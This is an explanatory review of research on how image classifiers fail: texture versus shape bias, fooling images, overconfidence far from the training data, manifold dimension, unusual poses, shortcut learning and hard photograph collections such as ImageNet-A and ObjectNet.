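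ImageNet, however, gives a network little reason to learn shapes. Geirhos and colleagues also tested a modified ResNet-50 that could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show the outline of an object. Its top five labels included the right one for 70.0% of ordinary photographs when it was trained on such photographs, but for only 10.0% of repainted ones when it was trained on those. Texture can serve as a shortcut, a cue that works well enough in training that the network doesn't have to learn much else.

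This result is the best support so far for the complaint that a classifier can use the wrong cue to reach a correct label. It also shows that the complaint applies only to networks trained in a certain way.

### Larger and different models

Shape bias has risen a lot since 2018. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) reports 87% for ViT-22B, a very large vision transformer. Transformers relate every patch of an image to every other, whereas convolutional networks combine neighbouring areas step by step. But *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers* (Jaini, Clark and Geirhos, 2023) reports a shape bias of only 42% for a much smaller transformer, so size and data probably matter more than design.

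Jaini and colleagues got the highest figures from text-to-image models, which produce a picture from a written description. To classify an image with Imagen or Stable Diffusion, they added noise to it, had the model reconstruct it once for each description, such as "a bad photo of a cat", and chose the label whose reconstruction came closest to the original. For the third model, Parti, they directly computed how probable the image was under each description.

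| Tested on cue-conflict images | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 96% |
| ResNet-50, ordinary photographs | 22% |
| ResNet-50, repainted photographs | 81% |
| CLIP, 80 wordings per label | 57% |
| CLIP, one wording per label | 80% |
| ViT-22B | 87% |
| Parti | 92% |
| Stable Diffusion | 93% |
| Imagen | 99% |

On this measure, Imagen is more shape-biased than the average person. Jaini and colleagues suspected that the added noise was responsible, since it destroys fine texture before it destroys large outlines. They trained a ResNet-50 on images with the same kind of noise, which raised its shape bias from 21% to 57%, and to 78% when they also added noise to the test images. Noise in both places brought the network's shape bias closer to the human figure, but reduced its accuracy on a set of 17 difficult image collections from 56% to 43%.

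The two rows for CLIP are another reason for caution. CLIP, a vision-language model trained on images and text together, labels an image by comparing it with written descriptions. With the same weights, its shape bias fell from 80% to 57% when each label had 80 wordings instead of one, although its accuracy on the difficult images rose from 55% to 71%. Shape bias is just as easy to shift in models that answer in full sentences. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) finds that asking such a model to identify the "shape" or the "texture" in a picture changes its shape bias without much effect on its accuracy. Shape bias in these models depends partly on the wording, so it would be misleading to treat it as a fixed property of what the model has learned, as researchers did for ResNet-50.

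Training with language may still encourage the use of shape. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) compares ordinary image networks with networks also trained with language. On cue-conflict images made from a collection of small photographs, the ordinary networks still relied mostly on texture, while the language-guided ones relied markedly more on shape.

### Does the test measure texture?

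Other researchers have questioned whether cue-conflict images can support the conclusion. Style transfer covers the whole picture, including the background, so the elephant skin fills far more of the image than the cat does. *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022) reported that shape bias rose in every model tested as the background texture became less noticeable. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) describes a test of 86 networks on images with the background texture removed. Shape bias rose substantially, by about as much as training on repainted photographs raises it on the standard images. Geirhos and colleagues had already found that the networks' preference for texture was weaker in a control experiment, which used texture-filled silhouettes on a white background.

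Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, add that the transferred "texture" often includes colours and pieces of outline. The icons people clicked on were also silhouettes, which may have made them more likely to choose by shape. The researchers object to the forced choice as well, because a network may follow the more conspicuous of two cues in a strange picture without depending on it in ordinary ones.

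So they removed one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy was left. To remove texture, they smoothed the surfaces but kept the edges. To disrupt shape, they cut the picture into a grid and shuffled the tiles. A 3 × 3 grid breaks up the overall outline, and a 6 × 6 grid also breaks up smaller parts. Twenty people took the same test, this time with written category names instead of icons. The table gives accuracy on the changed pictures as a share of accuracy on the originals.

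| Tested | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Texture smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% |

If the basic ResNet-50 depended mainly on texture, smoothing should have hurt it most and fine shuffling should have done little harm, since the tiles keep their texture, but the reverse happened. Burgert and colleagues conclude that the model depends on local shape, meaning the form of small parts such as an ear or a wheel. Their method is also imperfect, because shuffling adds artificial edges between tiles and smoothing leaves some texture behind, but these flaws seem unlikely to explain a drop to 28%.

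The basic ResNet-50 needed small details to be intact far more than people did, so it still used cues differently, even if "texture" was the wrong name for them. CLIP's profile is close to the human one. Burgert and colleagues also found that networks trained on aerial photographs depend heavily on texture and that those trained on medical images depend more on colour. Surface texture is a sensible cue for telling fields from housing estates, so relying on it is not a defect in itself.

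Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, also find problems with how shape bias is calculated. A network that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right has the same shape bias, 80%, as one that gets 80% and 20% right, although the second recognises ten times as many of both. The usual test also ignores labels outside its own categories. Under this restriction, a range of convolutional networks had average accuracies of 20% for shape and 30% for texture, a shape bias of 40%. With all 1,000 labels allowed, the accuracies were 4% and 21%, a shape bias of about 16%, and on average three-quarters of the answers matched neither the shape nor the texture. When 88 participants tried to name the cues in the images, they agreed well on the shapes but poorly on the textures.

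Kim and colleagues therefore built a new benchmark that shows shapes and textures in separate pictures and records how high the correct label ranks among all the labels. On this benchmark, ResNet-50's preference for texture is 0.49, where 0.5 means no preference, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images. Separate pictures can show which cues a network is able to use, but not which one it follows when they disagree, as they did on the printed turtle. The result for the cat with elephant skin still describes what ResNet-50 does with that picture, but it is no longer safe to infer from it that the network normally recognises cats by their fur.

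### Does a stronger shape bias stop adversarial examples?

A network that classified images by overall shape might be immune to both noise and adversarial perturbations. In *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures*, Geirhos told Quanta Magazine that a little noise quickly distorts an image's local structure, while the object's shape survives a lot of it. Adversarial perturbations are also small and local.

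The evidence on distorted images is mixed. Geirhos and colleagues found that the network trained on repainted photographs performed better on most of the distortions in their first set of tests, but not on blur. On a second benchmark, with 15 kinds of noise, blur, bad weather and digital damage, its error score was 77.3, slightly worse than the ordinary ResNet-50's 76.7. Only training on both repainted and ordinary photographs clearly improved the score, to 69.3. Burgert and colleagues cite later work which found that repainting may improve robustness for reasons unrelated to shape bias, and that neither a shape bias nor a texture bias reliably predicts how well a network performs on new kinds of images.

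Even clear success against noise would not show that the network trained on repainted photographs can withstand an attack, which Geirhos and colleagues did not test. Random distortions are a much weaker test than an attack because their effects on the score mostly cancel out. A network that responds to outlines still adds up many small contributions from pixels, and an attacker can still push them all in the same direction.

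Handwritten digits in black ink on white have practically no surface texture, yet Goodfellow and colleagues' attack worked on nearly all of them. Daniely and Mehalel's proof covers networks with random weights, which have no learned bias towards texture. Such a bias therefore can't be the general cause of adversarial examples, though it may make some of them easier to find, perhaps including the turtle.

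Researchers have also studied whether making a network resistant to attack increases its preference for shape. In adversarial training, a network learns from perturbed images so that small perturbations no longer change its label. Kim and colleagues measured 12 ResNet-50 networks trained this way. On cue-conflict images, their preference for shape had risen by more than in networks whose training was meant to teach shape. If the figures are taken at face value, resistance to attack and the use of shape go together, as the natural argument predicts.

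On the new benchmark, however, adversarial training had no significant effect on the preference and did not make the networks better at using either cue. Kim and colleagues point out that a shape-bias score can rise simply because a network has become less sensitive to texture. Adversarial training could plausibly have this side effect, since a network that must ignore small changes to pixels will probably also ignore some fine texture.

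## Patterns without an object that networks label with near certainty

The altered panda and the printed turtle each show a real object, so one label on the network's list is right. A fooling image shows no object, so the sensible output would be low confidence for every label. Fooling images therefore show how much an image can differ from real pictures of an object and still receive that object's label. Altered photographs cannot show this because they differ only slightly from real ones.

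### Breeding pictures with a classifier as the judge

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) arrived at fooling images while trying to make recognisable pictures of the things on a classifier's list. They used an evolutionary algorithm, which changes candidates at random and keeps the changes that score better. Their algorithm kept one champion image per label. At each step it copied a random champion, mutated the copy and ran it through the network. If the copy scored higher for any label than that label's champion, the copy replaced it.

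They stored the images in two ways. In the direct encoding, every pixel value started at random and mutated independently, so the results looked like television static. In the indirect encoding, the algorithm mutated a small network that takes a pixel's position and returns its colour. Passing the horizontal position through a bell curve makes the two halves of the picture mirror each other, and passing the vertical position through a sine wave repeats a pattern from top to bottom. This encoding can produce recognisable pictures, since visitors to the website Picbreeder had already bred some with it by selecting the images they liked.

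The evolved images were scored by LeNet, which classifies handwritten digits with an error rate of 0.94%, and by a copy of AlexNet trained on ImageNet. The table gives the median confidence that the evolution reached.

| Network | Direct encoding | Indirect encoding |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet (digits) | 99.99% after 200 generations | 99.99% after 200 generations |
| AlexNet (ImageNet) | 21.59% after 20,000 generations | 88.11% after 5,000 generations |

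Evolved images fooled the digit network almost at once, though none looked like a digit. On ImageNet, static was much less effective, but it still reached at least 99% confidence for 45 of the 1,000 labels. AlexNet's median confidence for photographs it labeled correctly was 86.7%. The regular patterns got about the same confidence, so a user could not have told them from photographs by confidence alone.

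The low figure for static on ImageNet is probably due more to a weak search method than to the network's resistance to such images. When Nguyen and colleagues used the gradient to alter images instead of mutating them at random, they reached 99.99% confidence for ImageNet labels with images that were still mostly unrecognisable.

The regular patterns shared features with the objects the network labeled them as. The "starfish" had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, the "baseball" had red stitching on white, and the "remote control" had a grid of buttons. These links are easy to see once someone knows the label, and later experiments tested whether people can guess it. Many patterns repeated one element, and deleting some of the copies usually lowered the network's confidence a little. A network that relied on the overall arrangement of an object should have lost confidence as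 the copies multiplied, since a real remote control has a limited number of buttons. The effect of the copies fits the later finding by Burgert and colleagues that a basic ResNet-50 depends on the shape of small parts.

### A label for nonsense

Adding a label for "none of these" does not necessarily stop a network from being fooled. Nguyen and colleagues added their fooling images to the training set under a new label, retrained the network, and evolved new images against it. For the digits, they repeated this cycle until they had trained 15 networks. By then about a quarter of the training images were fooling images, but the last network still labelled newly evolved images as digits with a median confidence of 99.15%.

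On ImageNet, one round of retraining with 9,000 fooling images cut the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%. But when the researchers gave the retrained network 70 recognisable pictures from Picbreeder, it put 45 of them under the new label for fooling images. It had learned to spot the style of the indirect encoding, whether or not the picture showed a recognisable object. The researchers suspect that this style was easier to learn on ImageNet because the evolved patterns differ more from photographs than from handwritten digits.

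### Why confidence can rise with distance

Nguyen and colleagues mainly attribute this to the classifiers being discriminative, which means they estimate how probable each label is for a given image but not how probable the image itself is. Training only requires the borders between labels to put the training photographs on the correct sides. Every other possible image also falls on some side, and one far from the borders can get high confidence without resembling any training photograph. A generative model, which also estimates how probable the image is, could in principle lower its confidence in the label when the image is improbable. However, *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) weakens the case for this approach by citing work in which generative models rated unfamiliar images as highly probable.

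Hein and colleagues proved that high confidence far from the training data is nearly unavoidable in ReLU networks, where the non-linear step sets negative values to zero. For almost any input x, if all its values are multiplied by a factor α, the network's confidence in some label approaches 100% as α grows. The theorem requires the mild condition that no two labels have identical weights in any region where the network is linear.

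A network with a single input shows why. Suppose it sorts cats by weight w in kilograms, after training on kittens of about 1 kg and adults of about 3 kg, and has learned these scores:

kitten = max(0, 4 − w)  adult = max(0, w)

| Weight | Kitten score | Adult score | Label | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kg | 3 | 1 | Kitten | 88.1% |
| 2 kg | 2 | 2 | Tie | 50% |
| 3 kg | 1 | 3 | Adult | 88.1% |
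| 10 kg | 0 | 10 | Adult | 99.995% |
| 50 kg | 0 | 50 | Adult | above 99.999999% |

The network assigns the label "adult cat" far higher confidence for a 50 kg animal than for a real adult cat of 3 kg. Above 4 kg, the scores change linearly with weight, so the gap between them grows by 1 with every kilogram, and the confidence rises with it.

The proof works the same way with thousands of inputs. A ReLU network divides its input space into a finite number of straight-edged pieces and is linear within each. A straight path outwards never re-enters a piece it has left, so it eventually crosses its last border. After that, every score changes at a constant rate, and the fastest-growing score eventually takes a lead that keeps growing. Hein and colleagues also proved that a radial basis function network, the kind Goodfellow and colleagues had tried, gives its labels closer and closer to equal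 probabilities as inputs move far from its training data.

Pixel values cannot grow without limit, so the theorem does not strictly apply to images. The researchers therefore tested networks trained on several collections, including CIFAR-10, which holds small photographs in ten categories. They multiplied random noise, typically by about 8, until the CIFAR-10 network reached 99.9% confidence, and then brought any values outside the valid range back to its limits. Confidence stayed above 95% for 99.9% of these images. Even on smoothed noise that nobody had tuned, the network's average confidence was 82.5%, compared with 94.9% on its own test photographs.

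To remedy this, they added noise images to the training and required equal probabilities for all labels on them. They also searched near each noise image for the version with the highest confidence, a technique adapted from adversarial training. Average confidence on noise tuned to fool the network fell from 100% to 11.2%, close to the ideal of 10%, and the error rate on ordinary test photographs did not rise. Confidence on photographs of house numbers fell from 80.0% to 26.3%, but on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with other categories, it stayed at 76.4%. As with the "fooling" label, training lowered confidence on the kind of nonsense it included, but this hardly carried over to ordinary-looking photographs of unfamiliar objects.

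### How many dimensions does "cat" have?

The evolved images prove that a network's region for a label contains nonsense, but they leave open how much. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, tried to measure it. They define a network's "perceptual manifold" for a concept c as every image that the network assigns to c with more than 90% confidence:

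{ x in [0, 1]ᴰ : p(c | x) > 0.9 }

D is the number of input values, 3,072 for CIFAR-10. For ImageNet they lowered the threshold to 80%.

To collect samples, they start with an image of uniform random noise and follow the gradient of the logarithm of p(c | x), cutting values back to the range from 0 to 1 after each step. They stop as soon as the confidence passes the threshold. With up to a million samples per set, they work out how the images vary. The covariance matrix of the samples has D eigenvalues λ₁, …, λ_D, each of which gives the variance along one of D perpendicular directions. The participation ratio turns them into one number:

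d = (λ₁ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_D²)

If the variance is equal in k directions and zero in the rest, d equals k. For example, with variances of 1, 1 and 0, d is 2² / 2 = 2. If one direction dominates, as with variances of 10, 1 and 1, d is 12² / 102, or about 1.4.

| Network and input size | Network's samples | Natural photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Standard CIFAR-10 network, 3,072 values | about 3,060 | about 10 |
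| ResNet-50 on ImageNet, 150,528 values | over 130,000 | about 20 |
| CLIP, "cat", 3,072 values | 2,650 | 10 |
| CLIP, "bedroom" and other scenes, 150,528 values | over 135,000 | about 20 |

A second method, which compares each sample's distances to its two nearest neighbours, gave a dimension of at least 500 for the standard CIFAR-10 network and about 20 for photographs. Salvatore and colleagues treat 500 as a lower bound because the method needs impractically many samples when the true dimension is high.

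The number of possible images usually grows exponentially with the dimension. If every independent direction had ten distinguishable settings, 20 directions would allow 10²⁰ images and 3,060 would allow 10³⁰⁶⁰. The researchers call the mismatch "exponential misalignment" because they see it as a small instance of the problem of aligning AI with human intentions.

For CLIP, the set consists of images whose similarity to a written description is at least 0.6. As a control, the researchers typed a meaningless string, "kjdbfkw hsafj asjf gjkbg", and its set had as many dimensions as the set for a bedroom. This is hard to interpret because the threshold is so high. Ordinary photographs reach only about 0.3 with short descriptions such as "an image of a cat", and white noise already reaches about 0.25. CLIP's set for "cat" therefore excludes typical photographs of cats and contains images that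 a search has optimized to score much higher. If a nonsense string gets an equally large set, the dimension shows how easily someone can steer CLIP's output in any direction, and very little about what CLIP has learned about bedrooms.

### From many dimensions to short distances

Salvatore and colleagues argue that the number of dimensions explains adversarial examples. In a room, a random point is usually closer to a sheet than to a thread, because only the directions that the sheet does not cover add to the distance. The same applies in image space. The squared distance between two random images averages D/6, which is 512 for CIFAR-10. From a random image to a flat set with d dimensions and no edges, it averages only

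(D − d) / 6

The squared distance is about 509 when d = 20 and 2 when d = 3,060. Real sets have edges, so the researchers also modelled them as ellipsoids of limited size. In that model, the squared distance fell from about 500 for low-dimensional sets to about 50 for full-dimensional ones. By this argument, the network's "cat" set passes close to every picture of a dog or a lorry, so an attacker can move any of these pictures into the set with a small change.

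The ellipsoids do not fully support the explanation. An attack on CIFAR-10 can usually change each value by up to 8 of the 255 steps, so the squared length of the whole change is at most 3,072 × (8/255)², or about 3. Such an attack could not reach a set at a squared distance of 50, so the evidence for the explanation has to come from real networks.

The researchers used 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public ranking by robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network still labels correctly under the strongest attacks tried within a fixed budget. Networks with higher robust accuracy had sets with fewer dimensions, and the search had to move further from the starting noise. The squared distance was close to zero for standard networks and about 600 for the sets with the fewest dimensions, which is more than the typical distance between two random images.

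Four of these networks show how the samples change:

| Robust accuracy | Dimensions (participation ratio) | What the samples look like |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | about 3,060 | Noise |
| 43.2% | 1,397 to 3,016, depending on the label | Nothing recognisable |
| 60.0% | 307 for dog, 289 for horse | A recognisable dog and horse |
| 71.1% | 140 for horse, 133 for dog, 80 for deer | A recognisable horse, dog and deer |

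Salvatore and colleagues judged by eye which samples were recognisable. Even the most robust networks averaged about 250 dimensions, and most of their samples still looked like noise.

### Dimension, volume and the starting noise

The paper describes a set with 3,060 of 3,072 dimensions as filling nearly all of image space, which cannot be right if "filling" means volume. No image can get more than 90% confidence for two labels at once, so the sets for the ten labels don't overlap, and on average each takes up at most a tenth of the space. For ImageNet's thousand labels, the average is at most a thousandth. The sets can still come close to every image. For example, a thousand evenly spaced intervals, each 0.00001 long, cover only 1% of a line from 0 to 1, yet no point on the line is more than about 0.0005 from one of them. High dimensions make this easier. For a simple artificial dataset,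 Gilmer, Metz and colleagues proved a limit on the average distance to the nearest error that depends on the error rate, in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018).

The sampling method is a more serious problem. The search begins with noise and stops at the first image over the threshold, so each sample lies on the edge of the set, near its starting point. For a standard network the search barely moves, which means that the samples are still almost pure noise. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, give a formula for how the participation ratio depends on the number of samples N. For pure noise it reduces to

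measured dimension ≈ 1 / (1/N + 1/D)

With a million samples, this gives 3,063 for CIFAR-10 and about 130,800 for ImageNet. Salvatore and colleagues reported about 3,060 and over 130,000, so for standard networks they may have measured the dimension of their own starting noise. CLIP fits this explanation less well, because its 2,650 for CIFAR-10 is below the value for pure noise and its 135,000 for ImageNet is above it.

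The short distance behind these figures is still a real finding, since it means that almost any patch of static is very close to an image that the network labels "cat" with 90% confidence. But this restates the weakness that the dimension was meant to explain. The correlation across the 18 networks is also partly built in. A robust network is one that keeps its labels when an image changes slightly, so the search has to move further from the noise, and the further it moves, the less the samples vary like noise. The recognisable dogs and horses are better evidence, because a long search could just as well have ended in another meaningless pattern.

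In an earlier measurement, reported in *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) avoided the noise by starting from a training photograph of another category. They let the image change only along a few random directions, then added directions until the search could reliably produce the chosen label at 50% confidence. On CIFAR-10, fewer than 72 of the 3,072 directions were enough, which by their theory means that each set has more than 3,000 dimensions. So the high dimension doesn't depend entirely on how Salvatore and colleagues sampled.

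However, networks with higher-dimensional sets tended to cope better with random noise, blur and similar damage, and both larger training sets and wider networks raised the dimension. Both results may hold, because resisting random damage differs from resisting an attacker and the two studies measured dimension differently. But if training on more photographs improves a network and raises the dimension of its concepts, a high dimension can't by itself be a sign of poor understanding.

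### What people would accept as a cat

Salvatore and colleagues consider everything the network confidently labels "cat", but for people they use only photographs of cats. This leaves out other images that people would accept, such as a cat photograph with faint noise over it, and including those would make the human count much larger.

If someone made a huge number of copies of one cat photograph, each with fresh noise too faint to notice, everyone would call all of them cats. The copies would differ only in their noise, which varies equally in all 3,072 directions, so their participation ratio would be 3,072, slightly more than for the network. The ratio doesn't depend on overall scale, so it would be the same however faint the noise was. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), a paper on transformers, describes a milder form of this effect, in which noise of equal strength in all directions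 raises the ratio towards the full number of dimensions.

With thousands of different cat photographs and the same faint noise, the differences between the photographs swamp the noise, and the ratio falls back to about 10. Shrinking each photograph to a quarter of the frame and filling the rest with static raises the ratio to about 230, if the values in the photographs have a standard deviation of about 0.25. This is close to the average of 250 for the most robust networks.

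All three collections contain only cats, and their dimensions are 3,072, 10 and 230. The participation ratio describes how a particular collection varies and cannot measure the size of a human concept. The contrast between 3,060 and 10 is therefore largely due to how the researchers chose the two collections. A fairer comparison would use one rule for both, such as starting from static and changing it until a person reports a cat.

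Standard networks would probably compare badly with human viewers. After a change too small to notice, a person still sees static, but a network can confidently label it "cat". This difference doesn't depend on the number of dimensions. Having to choose a label doesn't fully explain the network's confidence either, because it could choose one with only 10% confidence.

Fooling images support the complaint that a network's concepts have the wrong boundaries. They also give some support to the complaint that it relies on the wrong cues, since red stitching on white was enough to produce the label "baseball" without a ball. They are much weaker evidence that the network has no concept at all. AlexNet applies the label "starfish" to photographs of starfish as well as to orange patterns on blue, and nothing would lead a system with no concept of a starfish to group the two.

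## Unaltered photographs that classifiers get wrong

Classifiers also mislabel unaltered photographs, such as those of an overturned school bus or a cow on a beach. These are called out-of-distribution inputs because similar images were rare or absent in the training data.

An attacker searches for a small change to an image that makes the network fail, so a successful attack proves that such a change exists but not that the network often fails in ordinary use. Researchers can measure how often it fails by testing it on unaltered photographs, as long as they haven't picked the photographs for being difficult. They can often also identify a likely cause, such as the missing grass around the cow, and test it.

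### Familiar objects in unusual poses

Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, tested how well a network recognises traffic objects from any angle. They bought about 100 realistic 3D models and kept the best 30, each with a different ImageNet label, such as school bus, cab or traffic light. They first checked that the network could recognise computer-generated pictures of these objects. Inception V3, the network that the printed turtle fooled, correctly labelled 83.2% of the pictures generated from 36 ordinary viewpoints per object, compared with 77.5% of ImageNet photographs.

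Then they turned each object to random angles, moved it to random positions in front of a plain background and varied the lighting. For the median object, the network got only 3.09% of the pictures right. It easily recognised a school bus from the front, but failed when the bus had flipped over or was too close to the camera.

A classifier in a car on the road would not be wrong 97% of the time, because buses are nearly always upright, while the experiment gave every angle the same weight. Only the centre of the object had to lie within the frame, so some pictures probably show little more than a small, distant shape or a close-up of one side. Alcorn and colleagues report that people can recognise many of the mislabelled objects, but also call labelling an object in an arbitrary pose an ill-posed task.

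Another of their experiments started from poses that the network had labelled correctly and changed one setting at a time. Tipping the typical object forwards or backwards to a random angle caused an error 83% of the time. A tilt of about 8° or a sideways shift of two pixels could be enough to cause an error.

Unlike the network that labelled the panda a gibbon, Inception V3 usually had low confidence when it was wrong. Its median confidence was 21% for wrong labels and 41% for correct ones. But across the 30 objects, it also gave 797 different wrong labels with at least 70% confidence.

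The researchers tested other networks on 1,350 poses per object that Inception V3 had mislabelled with at least 90% confidence. AlexNet got 99.9% of them wrong and ResNet-50 got 99.4% wrong. But AlexNet also mislabelled 99.67% of random poses, so these figures are limited evidence that the networks share specific weaknesses. AlexNet gave the same wrong label as Inception V3 in 10.1% of its errors, and ResNet-50 did so in 27.7%. Those rates are far above chance with 1,000 labels to choose from, but the networks usually gave different wrong labels. YOLOv3, which locates objects in a picture as well as labelling them, was trained on a different photograph collection and still got 75.5% of the poses wrong for the 13 objects it had labels for.

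Adding odd poses to the training data helped, but mostly with the objects in those pictures. After Alcorn and colleagues retrained AlexNet with them, its error rate on random poses of the same 30 models fell from 99.67% to 6.7%. On seven other 3D models from the same categories, it fell only from 99.81% to 89.2%. The network had learned what one particular bus looks like from all sides, but much less about how buses in general look when they turn over. However, the added pictures showed only one 3D model per category, which did little to make the network generalize.

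Networks trained on far more photographs make fewer errors on rotated objects. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier finding that a version of EfficientNet pre-trained on about 300 million images failed on 14.5% of random poses. The objects and poses differed from Alcorn's, so the two error rates aren't strictly comparable, but the drop from 97% is too large for those differences to explain fully.

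Ollikka and colleagues then gave people and other networks 147 pictures of 51 objects, with two labels to choose from for each picture, so guessing would be right half the time. People who could look as long as they liked got 98.9% of the rotated objects right, and the best of five image-only networks got 70.1%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the networks, because the researchers had chosen nearly half of the rotated pictures because they fooled EfficientNet. On the rest, the best network still reached 82%, while people were almost perfect. Among vision-language models, Gemini 1.5 Flash almost matched people at 97.7%, but the GPT-4 and Claude models of the time did clearly worse on rotated objects than on upright ones. When a picture was on screen for only 40 or 150 milliseconds, people's accuracy fell towards the level of the networks, though people and networks made different mistakes.

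### Animals at unfamiliar sites

A camera trap is a fixed camera that takes pictures whenever something warm or moving passes. Biologists use them to count wild animals and would like a classifier to sort the pictures. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) used 57,868 pictures of 15 kinds of animal from 20 sites in the American Southwest. They trained a network on pictures from ten sites, then tested it on pictures taken at the same sites on other days and at nine other sites.

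| Error rate | Familiar sites | New sites |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Picture cropped to the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% |

The error rate more than doubled at new sites, even though the mix of species was similar in both groups of sites. Cropping away most of the scenery halved the errors, which suggests that the scenery was misleading the network or that the animals were hard to find in it. But even with cropped images, the error rate more than doubled at new sites, so the scenery can't be the only cause. New sites also differ in light, camera angle and type of camera, and cropping doesn't remove those differences.

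These figures are closer to a natural error rate than those for random poses, because the cameras fire automatically, without a photographer to centre the animal or wait for good light, and biologists have to sort the same pictures. The researchers left out empty frames, but a biologist who set up the classifier at a new site could expect roughly this error rate. *WildIng* (2026) still uses pictures from this collection, together with photographs from the Serengeti, to test how well models perform when the region changes.

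The best-known example from Beery's paper is much weaker evidence. The researchers ran three photographs of cows through Clarifai, a commercial labelling service. It labelled a cow in an Alpine pasture "cow" with 99% confidence. The top five labels for a cow on a beach included "water" and "beach" but no animal, and the top five for the third photograph included "mammal" but not "cow". The researchers used these photographs to illustrate the problem, and "cow" may have ranked sixth.

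### Shortcuts

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) attributes such failures to shortcuts. A shortcut is a rule for choosing labels that works on the training data and on test data of the same kind, but fails when conditions change.

In one experiment, researchers trained a network to tell simple drawings of stars from drawings of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A network could sort these pictures by shape, by position or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. This one learned to use position. It did well on new pictures arranged in the same way, but when the researchers moved the stars and moons to other corners, it did no better than random guessing.

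Ordinary testing cannot expose such a rule. Researchers usually split one collection at random into training and test pictures, so any accidental pattern appears in both. The network could not have worked out from the training pictures that people cared about shape, because all three rules fitted equally well. Its error shows that it had not learned to tell stars from moons by shape, but a very intelligent learner given only those pictures might have chosen the same rule.

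Animals take shortcuts too. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to navigate a maze by telling apart similar colours, although rats see colour poorly. The rats were in fact smelling the paint. They had still learned something about the maze, though not what the experimenters thought they were testing.

Classifiers can take many shortcuts with photographs because objects tend to appear in certain places. If most cows in the training data stand on grass, grass is a good cue for "cow". Geirhos and colleagues cite a network that could label an empty green hillside a "herd of grazing sheep". People also recognise objects faster in their usual surroundings, but they lose much less accuracy than classifiers do when those surroundings are missing.

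A medical classifier can do well in tests by relying on a shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues describe a network that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example by a metal token visible on the scan, and to use the hospital's pneumonia rate in its predictions, but had learned little about pneumonia itself.

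A hypothetical example shows how well a network could score using only the token. Suppose two hospitals supply 1,000 scans each, with pneumonia in 400 scans from the first and 20 from the second. The network gives every scan from the first hospital the higher score. It is then tested on random pairs of patients, one with pneumonia and one without. In 59% of pairs, the sick patient comes from the first hospital and the healthy one from the second, so the network ranks them correctly. In another 39%, both come from the same hospital, so the network can only guess and is right half the time. It therefore ranks about 79% of all pairs correctly without using any information about the lungs. At a third hospital, where every scan carries the same token, it would rank only half the pairs correctly.

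These errors are better evidence than the altered panda that classifiers use the wrong cues. The pneumonia network's cue is known, so a doctor can test its effect by covering the token or trying scans from elsewhere. Such shortcuts are weaker evidence that a network has no concept at all of what it labels. Beery's network still labelled 59% of the whole pictures from new sites correctly, with 15 labels to choose from, so it had learned something about the animals that did not depend on familiar scenery.

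### Two collections of difficult photographs

In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) collected unaltered photographs that were as hard as possible for classifiers. They downloaded pictures for 200 ImageNet labels from Flickr, the wildlife site iNaturalist and a search engine, then ran them through two ResNet-50 networks. They threw out a picture if either network gave the correct label for any of ten crops, or gave that label more than 15% confidence. They then picked clear pictures from the rest by hand to make ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 photographs.

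The two networks used to select these photographs fail on all of them by construction. A freshly trained ResNet-50 got 2.17% right, although ordinary classifiers usually get at least 90% right on normal ImageNet photographs with the same 200 labels. The 2.17% figure is a poor guide to how often ResNet-50 fails in practice. For dragonflies, the team downloaded 81,413 pictures, and only 8,925 of them, or 11%, remained after filtering. A picture was removed if even one crop was classified correctly, so 11% understates the usual error rate, but that rate is clearly far below 98%.

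More surprisingly, networks that were not used to select the photographs also misclassified most of them. DenseNet-121, which has a different design, got about 2% right. The graduate students who helped build the collection and had memorised its labels got an estimated 90% right.

Hendrycks and colleagues looked through tens of thousands of candidate photographs and found recurring causes of error. Networks associated wood with nails, snow with shovels and hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds. Other errors are harder to explain. A swimming alligator was classified as a cliff, a lynx or a fox squirrel, depending on the frame.

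They also made a smaller collection, ImageNet-O, of 2,000 photographs of things that are not on ImageNet's list but that ResNet-50 labelled with high confidence. The list includes triceratops, for example, but not T. rex. Like the fooling images, these photographs get confident labels for things they don't show, though a T. rex at least looks like something on the list.

The photographs in *ObjectNet* were collected without using a network to select them. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) paid people to photograph objects in their own homes, and randomly assigned the object's orientation, the room and the camera position. A chair might lie on its back in a bathroom. Because the background varied independently of the object, it could not help a network to guess the label. The objects were mostly centred and unobstructed, which made the 50,000 photographs easier than ImageNet's in that respect.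 On the 113 categories that the two datasets share, networks from 2012 to 2018 did 40–45% worse on ObjectNet than on ImageNet.

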